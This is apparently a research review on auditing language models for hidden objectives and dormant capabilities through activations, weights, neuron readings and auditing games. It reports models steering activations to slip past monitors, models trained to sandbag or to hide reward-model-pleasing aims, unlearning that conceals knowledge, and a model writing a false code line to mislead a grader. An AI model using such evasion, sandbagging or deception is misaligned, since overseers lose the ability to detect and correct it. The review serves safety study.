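To evade an internal audit deliberately, a model would need a reason to try, some knowledge of what the auditors monitor, and some influence over the corresponding part of its activations. Detailed knowledge would be hard to get because SAEs trained with different seeds learn different rare features. Even a model that knew exactly how auditors train their SAEs couldn't work out which features a particular SAE lacks. Researchers have mostly studied whether models can influence their activations.

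In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 to write an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, and compared this with telling it not to think about them. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) turned this task into a benchmark and tested 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sentence exactly while thinking about a concept such as bread, and the researchers measured the size of the activations along a direction for that concept.

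Every model could strengthen the concept when asked. Most could also roughly match a requested intensity from 1 to 4, and many could concentrate the concept in one part of the sentence, but none could confine it to a chosen layer. When told not to think about the concept, most models reduced it to about the level it had when nobody mentioned it, and the monitors that Kowalski and colleagues tested usually failed to detect it.

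A missed detection doesn't necessarily mean that a model hid something it was using. Copying a sentence about a crowded bus doesn't require the concept of bread, so a monitor may have little to find when that concept is at its ordinary level. A model that used knowledge of explosives to write instructions would have to keep that knowledge active in some form, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can use a concept while suppressing its usual signs.

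The ability doesn't simply increase with model size. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' overall scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models tested, scored highest. Two Olmo models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training, scored between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training and about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training targeted the ability. It may be a by-product of learning to follow instructions. A commenter on *Measuring activation control in LLMs*, a summary of the work, suggested that a model told to avoid bread might represent "avoid bread" along a different direction from the one it uses for bread, so a monitor for bread would miss it.

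*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, in which people get feedback on their own brain activity, to language models. The models saw sentences labelled according to the activation each one produced along some direction, then were asked to produce activations that matched a given label. They did better with directions that had a clear meaning or explained a large share of the variance. The directions they could control covered far fewer dimensions than the whole activation space. SAEs are also most likely to learn high-variance directions, so models seem to have the least control over the directions an SAE is most likely to miss.

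Some of this apparent control may come from word choice. A model that writes a kind sentence will produce the activations that go with kindness, whether or not it has any access to them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed the effect of word choice by making models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and showing them a score after each. Four open models showed no reliable control, only small effects that varied with the model and the dataset.

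*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) largely explains the disagreement. When models could choose their sentences, some moved their own scores by up to 24 points on a 100-point scale, but other models of similar skill could move those scores just as far by writing the sentences for them. When the sentence was fixed, three of ten models still showed some control. Their scores were higher when they tried to raise them than when they tried to lower them, by 1.8 points for the best model and 0.4 for the weakest.

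Baldelli and colleagues then used the scores of six monitors for properties such as deception. None of the eight models learned to lower the scores, though one could raise them slightly. Telling the models what the monitor detected made their performance worse. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and their weights were fixed during the test, so stronger models might do better.

Evidence from what models write supports the same conclusion. OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought even when told that someone is monitoring them, although larger models do somewhat better. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview and other recent models a password to keep secret, and none could do so reliably over long conversations. In a test that required completing a hidden side task without being caught, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long chains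 of thought, up from roughly zero for earlier models.

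## Can auditors search the weights instead?

A capability that stays dormant throughout an audit doesn't show up in the recorded activations, but it must be somewhere in the weights. If a model writes an exploit only after it sees a certain password, its weights must differ from those of any model of the same design that can't write it. The weights are finite, so an auditor with access to the model can read every one of them, whereas nobody can go through every possible input.

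### Counting the parts of one model

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads and an MLP, a block of 14,336 neurons that processes one token at a time. In total, the model has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 neurons.

Each neuron performs a short calculation on the activation h:

1. It takes the dot products of h with two vectors of weights.
2. It passes one result through a smooth relative of ReLU, called the gate, and multiplies it by the other. The product, a, is how strongly the neuron is active.
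3. It adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's output vector.

A neuron therefore has three vectors of 4,096 weights, or 12,288 weights. Together the neurons hold about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights. Labelling every neuron at one minute each would take about 7,600 hours, but a thousand copies of a language model working in parallel could finish in a day.

The output vector is especially useful to an auditor because it is the same for every input. Even if a neuron was inactive on every audit input, the auditor can use its output vector to study what the neuron would contribute if it became active.

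### From parts to mechanisms

Labelling every neuron correctly would not reveal which neurons work together. Llama's neurons form about 105 billion pairs, and examining each pair for a minute would take 200,000 years. They also form about 10⁵⁰ groups of ten. One of these groups could carry out a dangerous procedure even if every neuron in it also had ordinary uses.

An auditor can narrow this down by calculating which neurons influence which. A neuron's direct effect on a later one depends on the dot products between its output vector and the later neuron's input vectors. Researchers call such a connection a virtual weight. But 458,752 output vectors share 4,096 dimensions, or 112 per dimension, so nearly every pair of neurons in different layers has some connection by chance.

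Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study these accidental connections, which they call interference weights, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Two components that never interact on real text can still have a large virtual weight between them, which makes them look like parts of one mechanism. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many virtual weights that went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connected were never active together. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored its virtual weights by how much they affected the output and whether they helped or harmed the model's predictions.

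If researchers could reliably identify interference weights, they could delete them and read the model's mechanisms from the remaining weights. But this is risky when auditors are looking for dormant capabilities. A connection that matters only after a password appears is unused across millions of ordinary tokens, so a rule that discards unused connections would discard it too.

### Are single neurons readable?

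Researchers turned to learned dictionaries largely because neurons seemed unreadable. In 2023, Anthropic described a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The company split the 512 neurons in that neuron's layer into more than 4,000 features, and much of the field adopted this approach.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reopened the question in their work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", but an automated description based on the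 text that activates it doesn't mention John.

To read output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, an Anthropic tool that translates a vector into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They used it to test three common objections to studying neurons:

- **Neurons mix unrelated concepts.** A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
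- **Meanings change between layers.** When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, most outputs still favoured the same words.
- **Facts are scattered.** This one held up, but the neurons involved in a fact generally represented concepts related to it.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives figures for the third test. In 15 of 18 cases, the researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to erase a fact. When they disrupted the neurons linked to who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez, apparently because the remaining clues still pointed to a Latin American writer.

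This result only partly helps an auditor. The parts of a fact have readable meanings, but each one is broad and harmless on its own. An auditor can't tell from a neuron for Latin American literature which novels the model can describe, and couldn't tell from a neuron for organic chemistry which compounds it can help someone make.

Other groups also find neurons more orderly than expected. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents do, and that about 100 neurons can control one grammatical behaviour. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only some of its neurons on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

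Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, models used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions can thus help auditors find inputs outside their sample, which they would need to activate a dormant feature. But a neuron that had never been strongly active would be much harder to describe.

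Their colleague Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He attributes the confusing neurons in one well-known image model mostly to faults in its architecture and to weak tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

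inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how far the sparsity result extends by applying the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if individual neurons stay readable, auditors of larger models will have many more of them to piece together for each token.

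Clean neurons would not remove superposition from the residual stream either, since there would still be 112 output vectors for each dimension. Most of this evidence also concerns what neurons usually do. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A second role that appeared once in a billion tokens would almost certainly be missing from the neuron's description.

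### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Auditors can greatly narrow the search if they have an earlier version of the model that they trust. Subtracting its weights from the new ones leaves only what changed.

LoRA adapters show how much this can help. An adapter replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA,

where A has only r rows and B has only r columns. Whatever the adapter learned, it can respond to at most r directions in the matrix's input and change at most r directions in its output. A typical adapter with r = 16, applied to all seven weight matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers, gives an auditor 7 × 32 × 16 = 3,584 pairs of directions to examine, and the auditor can rank them by how large a change they make. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit on the number of directions, but subtraction still removes everything that stayed the same.

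In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could help with this kind of comparison. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons for a given concept, using the passages that most activated each neuron, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings. The selection required no training or labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Using them to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

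The researchers then ran a blind audit of 68 adapters, 63 of them from public sources. According to 新智元, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a secret word that the model gave hints about but would never say. The other ten were clean. The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which knew nothing about how each model had been trained. It examined each of the 58 altered models three times with each of three sets of tools:

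| Tools | Correct audits, out of 174 |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Much of the improvement comes from comparing the weights with the originals. Steering along the changed directions added 21 percentage points, and neuron readings added another 14.

One adapter made the model bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor still identified it in all three attempts when it had neuron readings. This is direct evidence that auditors can sometimes find a dormant behaviour from the weights. Shone and Dunlap think this works because fine-tuning reuses neurons that already have recognisable meanings from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general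 text.

These adapters are probably easier to audit than a real product. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves strong traces, even in its activations on unrelated text, whereas a developer's fine-tuning covers many subjects and changes a lot at once. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers using descriptions of what each adapter had been trained to do, which auditors of an unknown model wouldn't have. Ten clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because even if the auditor cleared all ten, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

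### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning, and usually judge success by the model's score on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 publicly available models trained to forget the knowledge tested by WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

Some of these models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

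新智元 describes two ways the methods kept models from giving the answers. Some behaved like a backdoor: when a model read cybersecurity text, an added disturbance disrupted its later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. With four others (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers, but neurons that are active on all text suppressed it near the end. TAR had made these neurons up to hundreds of times as active as before, and the other three had made them 3 to 50 times as active.

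In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. That alone is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because neurons restored from the original model may bring information back. Fifty neurons of the size found in Llama 3.1 8B have about 600,000 weights, which is ample room for the answers to 1,987 four-option questions, since those take fewer than 4,000 bits.

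A second experiment avoids this problem. Two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's activations in one consistent direction whenever it processed cybersecurity questions. When the researchers deleted that direction, the share of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Deleting a direction doesn't restore any old weights, so the knowledge must have survived elsewhere in the model.

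*Erase or Hide?* (2025) measured how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the target knowledge. Real erasure should weaken the neurons that raise it, but the study found that unlearning methods tended to leave those neurons in place and create others that counteracted them. 新智元 describes a 2024 experiment in which Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), Kodama, Cohen and colleagues study the distinction between erasing and hiding knowledge in two-layer networks small enough for researchers to read the stored knowledge directly from the weights.

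A developer could thus realistically hide a capability by accident through unlearning. The training objective is to lower a score, and suppressing an answer in one place probably takes a smaller change than altering the dozens or hundreds of neurons behind each fact, many of which the model also uses for other things. The remaining nine models may have lost the knowledge, or may hold it in a form this test doesn't detect.

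### When there is no clean version

All these comparisons assume that the earlier version lacks the capability. If the model acquired it in pretraining, the base model and the fine-tuned model both have it, and subtraction cancels it out. Fine-tuning might also add only a small switch that activates an existing skill, in which case the comparison would show only the switch.

Comparing the model with a still earlier version doesn't help much. The weights are random before pretraining, so the difference between them and the finished weights reflects everything the model has learned. A developer who saved checkpoints during pretraining could compare neighbouring ones, but each difference would still include whatever the model learned from billions of tokens. A separately trained model can't serve as the baseline, because it started from different random weights, so neuron 2,760 in one model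 has no particular relation to neuron 2,760 in the other.

Even with a good reference, the largest difference may not be the important one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing had earlier helped to trace misalignment by finding the SAE latents whose activity differed most between two models. Latent attribution, the slope-based estimate from their later work, needs only one model. For a given answer and a latent with direction d, it is

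−(g · d) × ((h − h̄) · d),

where h is the activation, h̄ is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the slope of the model's loss on that answer. The first factor measures how much the answer depends on the direction, and the second how far the activation along it is from its average.

Suppose one latent is 2.5 units above its average and the loss falls by 0.2 for each additional unit. Its attribution is 0.5. Another latent is 10 units above average, but the loss falls by only 0.001 per unit, so its attribution is 0.01. A search for large activation differences would rank the second latent higher, although it hardly affects the answer.

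Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the two approaches on their model with bad health training and on one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. For the second, they used 148 pairs of good and bad answers. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution had a larger average effect than the top 100 by activation difference, and more of them could change the behaviour. The "provocative" latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Strengthening it raised misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. They expect activation differences to do even worse after broad fine-tuning, when many latents change for unrelated reasons.

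Latent attribution doesn't require a clean model, but it does require examples of the behaviour. It also relies on a straight-line estimate, which is poor where the slope changes quickly. The estimate is multiplied by the latent's distance from its average. A dormant latent is normally at or very near its average, so it receives almost no attribution however dangerous it might be.

### Splitting the weights into components

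Parameter decomposition needs neither a reference model nor examples of bad behaviour. Instead of treating neurons as the parts of a model, researchers look for new parts that each correspond to one piece of computation. These parts, called components, have the same shape as the weights and add up to them:

W = W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + …

A component can involve many neurons, and one neuron can belong to many components. In broad outline, recent versions of the method work as follows:

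1. Researchers split each weight matrix into many simple components. Each reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output.
2. They run the model on a sample input, and a small additional network estimates how important each component is for that input.
3. They remove some of the components with low estimated importance, wholly or partly, and run the model again. If the output changes, the estimates or the components were wrong, and training adjusts them.
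4. A penalty on total importance encourages the method to explain each input with as few components as possible.
5. Training repeats this over many inputs while keeping the sum of all components equal to the original weights.

Decomposing the weights helps auditors because, unlike an SAE, it leaves no residual. The components add up to the weights, so together they must contain every capability the model has, including dormant ones. The method also describes what the model does with its activations, which critics of activation-only methods want.

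The earliest versions mostly handled toy models. Researchers then applied one of them to parts of a larger model, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduces VPD, a version for whole language models trained on natural text. VPD searches adversarially for the combinations of components whose removal does the most damage, because a component could seem unimportant only because random removals had never exposed its role. VPD also penalises components that are needed on too many inputs, to favour simpler ones.

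The adversarial step varies which components the method removes, but the method still measures importance on sample inputs. Suppose two mechanisms are inactive on all of those inputs. The method could put each in its own component, merge them, or scatter their weights among a hundred meaningless fragments, and the outputs on the sample would be identical as long as the components had the same sum. The list of components would contain both mechanisms, but an auditor would have no way to recognise them.

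Auditors could still add up the components that no sample input needs and examine the total. If the total were close to zero, there would be little room for a dormant mechanism. In a large model it would probably be substantial, because it would include interference weights and the obscure knowledge that the sample didn't require. Separating a dangerous mechanism from the rest would again require an input that activates it or a good guess about what it does, and someone who planted the mechanism could have designed it to make that search computationally infeasible.

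Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the groups that pursued full decomposition longest, also no longer treats it as its main aim. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted over the past year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Both start from something the model is doing, so they suit active capabilities better than dormant ones.

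## What have audits of real and deliberately altered models found?

In an auditing game, one group of researchers secretly alters a model and another group tries to work out what changed. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the second group's conclusions. Developers also audit models before releasing them, but they have no known answer to check their conclusions against.

### A model that tries to please its graders

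Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, and to hide this aim. A reward model is an automatic grader that scores answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the two stages of training:

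1. The model read synthetic documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were not, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing why.

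The model also acted on preferences that the second stage had left out, so it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found the hidden objective, using a combination of SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

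The winning teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success is weaker evidence for internal audits than it looks. Anyone who searched that data for "reward model" could find the invented paper. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which let them repeat the audit with different tools. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the altered model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text without the synthetic documents. The first SAE may have mainly given the agents a complicated way to search the training data.

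When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different agent and an SAE trained only on general text, the SAE didn't reliably help. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have known biases. General text almost never discusses a made-up Oxford paper, so the training pressure to learn such a latent (p × s²) was tiny.

This is probably the closest any experiment has come to the situation auditors fear. The hidden idea shaped the model's answers, and another tool could detect it in the same layer's activations, but a standard SAE dictionary lacked it, even though no one had trained the model to evade SAEs.

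### A game about hidden skills

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran an auditing game about hidden capabilities instead of hidden aims. Their red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they performed worse on tests than they could, and three were benign. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. These are linear probes trained on the difference between a model playing an honest character and one playing a dishonest character. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

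| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on computer-security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits of phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, an enlarged copy of a small public model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have classified three correctly by calling all five benign. The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a benign one. But in the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed.

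Expectations can distort an audit, as they did with Yew. The red team made this model from Llama 3.1 8B by adding layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a bigger model. The blue team had the original Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted reference, but still gave a 95% chance that Yew was sandbagging. The team had expected a more capable model, so it found ordinary mistakes suspicious.

On Cedar, the deception probes did better than the blue team's conclusions, giving clearly raised scores across many tasks in both a middle layer and the last one. The blue team didn't rely on them because it couldn't tell whether they had picked up deception or something else. Its doubts were reasonable, since the probes also responded to harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that the red team had added to Baobab and Oak. On Oak, the probes failed to separate sandbagging from honest effort at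 all, but the blue team noticed during validation that something was wrong with them and set them aside.

After the game, both teams looked at whether SAEs would have helped. They used a public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, the model the red team had altered to make Cedar and Oak. Latents for programming errors, hedging and refusal were more prominent in the two sandbagging models than in the original. But the original model's most active latent during the tests was one for explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, even though it wasn't refusing anything. An auditor who saw this in an unknown model might well have concluded that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remain divided on whether SAEs would have changed the result.

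The red team wasn't allowed to train its models against internal detectors, so the game provides little evidence about a model that had adapted to them. It does show that the difficulty of detection depends heavily on the opponent. In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and made no false accusations, using only transcripts and prompts. Taylor and colleagues don't give a detection rate because there were only ten models and one blue team altogether.

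### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of models to measure which tools help. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to admit to it, using either a milder or a stronger method. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

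The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always chat with the target model, and in most tests it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool. The table shows the overall success rates they report for six of these set-ups.

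| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Another AI writes varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Another AI sets up conversations, and the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another AI writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

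The three best tools work without looking inside the model. The five that do look inside, including SAEs and steering, raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against admitting what they had learned. When that training was stronger, the five tools lowered success by three to four percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

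SAEs did help in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism towards AI regulation, but only when someone raised specific legislation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits of this model with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, because latents for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with either of two tools that used only the model's outputs.

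A more worrying case involved a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. An SAE latent closely related to the cheating was active. It represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents saw it but didn't work out what it meant, and went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Agents can also ignore a useful tool, as they did in two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion. A tool can mislead them too. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents spent their time investigating these confessions.

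A stronger auditor might close much of this gap. In Shone and Dunlap's audit of fine-tuned adapters, Claude Opus 5.5 did better with neuron readings than without them, though on different models. *AuditBench*'s success rates are also hard to apply to hidden capabilities for two reasons. All 14 behaviours are tendencies rather than abilities. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

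### Descriptions in place of a dictionary

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, introduced a tool in May 2026 that doesn't use a fixed list of directions. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, turns an activation into a short text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. It consists of two language models, both made from the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation where it would normally receive the vector for a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
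2. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector.
3. Training measures the squared distance between that vector and the original activation. It adjusts the reconstructor by ordinary regression and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the distance smaller.

This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to a person. In early runs that started from unprepared copies, the text sometimes became gibberish even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which typically brought the explained variance to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not using a hidden code.

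NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance, about the same as published SAEs, so they also leave a substantial residual. They have to leave out a great deal because a 500-token description with a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 8,500 bits, while a complete record of a 4,096-dimensional activation contains 32,768. Their reward also depends on squared distance, so it favours strong and common features, as an SAE's loss does.

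An NLA nevertheless has one large advantage over an SAE. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the audited model, so it doesn't need to learn that model's concepts from scratch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the model that tried to please reward models, training the NLA on general text that didn't mention the invented paper. Its descriptions still came to mention reward-model biases, and sometimes named the Oxford study, even for a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?"

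The researchers then gave auditing agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools. With an NLA and ordinary conversation, agents could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read an NLA description of this as a known bias of reward models. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that could search only the pretraining text, because those agents usually searched for "reward model" and found the false documents almost at once.

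These results have some weaknesses. The researchers used a language model to grade the agents' reports, and they changed its instructions to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The results also depended on which layer the NLA read. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model produced text about specific preferences but not about the reward models behind them. The verbaliser may also have drawn on its own memory of the Oxford study as well as on the activation. Its output would still help an auditor here, but it wouldn't show that the activation contained the idea.

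### When the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulation. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, so longer training may not solve the problem.

The errors follow a pattern that auditors can use. Statements about a text's general theme were correct more often than statements about its details, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were correct more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true statement also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

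The researchers could do these checks only for statements about the input text, which they could compare with the text itself. An auditor usually wants to know what a model is planning or suspects, and has no text to compare the description with. The rules of thumb may also work for these descriptions, but they are poorly suited to rare capabilities, because a rare capability would probably appear as a specific detail on very few tokens, as a typical confabulation does.

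NLAs also take a lot of computation. They write about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical, and auditors have to choose a sample. The verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a planted trigger that a model can't describe but other methods can detect.

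### Reading Claude Opus 4.6 before its release

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model answered, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

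In another case, the model had to use a calculator that the auditors had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and a separate method based on SAE latents supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

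The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, since a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. On real coding conversations, 4% of transcripts (two) met this criterion, and both were about designing tests. The share was above 5% on 10 of 16 test sets, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its visible text.

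On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA method found less awareness of being tested than the model's written reasoning did. The 50 tokens examined were a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's remarks about being tested didn't mention testing. The descriptions can therefore miss an idea that is important enough for the model to write down nearby.

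The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), also used NLAs. Asked to complete a task without using macros, the model used one and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. Its visible reasoning didn't explain why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA descriptions described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. The finding concerned the model's motive for writing a false line that was already visible in the program.

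### Anthropic's case against covert capabilities

Anthropic's most detailed argument about concealment is in its 186-page August 2026 Risk Report. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on August 14, a more capable model that the company hadn't disclosed before.

The report's first claim about misalignment is that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic defines a covert capability as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the mechanisms that the company uses to evaluate and control its behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises the evidence as poor performance by the models in four areas:

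- reasoning through a problem without writing the steps down;
- keeping something out of their written reasoning;
- disguising what their actions are for;
- misbehaving selectively, only when it is likely to go unnoticed.

Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because Anthropic treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned. If such a model couldn't hide it, Anthropic's checks might have a 95% chance of finding evidence. Finding none would then reduce the 5% to about 0.3%. If the model could hide it well enough to cut the chance of detection to 20%, finding nothing would reduce the 5% only to about 4%. (These numbers are illustrative and not Anthropic's.)

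Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false, and that it may have misjudged the models' covert capabilities. It also warns that relevant capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. The company raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent security incidents.

None of the four kinds of evidence depends on a complete inventory of the model's features, so the results would be the same even if Anthropic's dictionaries covered only half as many features as it had thought. The argument is that a model would need to plan any serious sabotage, that it can't plan much without writing its reasoning down, and that a person or an automated monitor reads what it writes. Tools that examine the model's internals play a supporting part, for example by checking whether a model behaved well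 only because it recognised a test.

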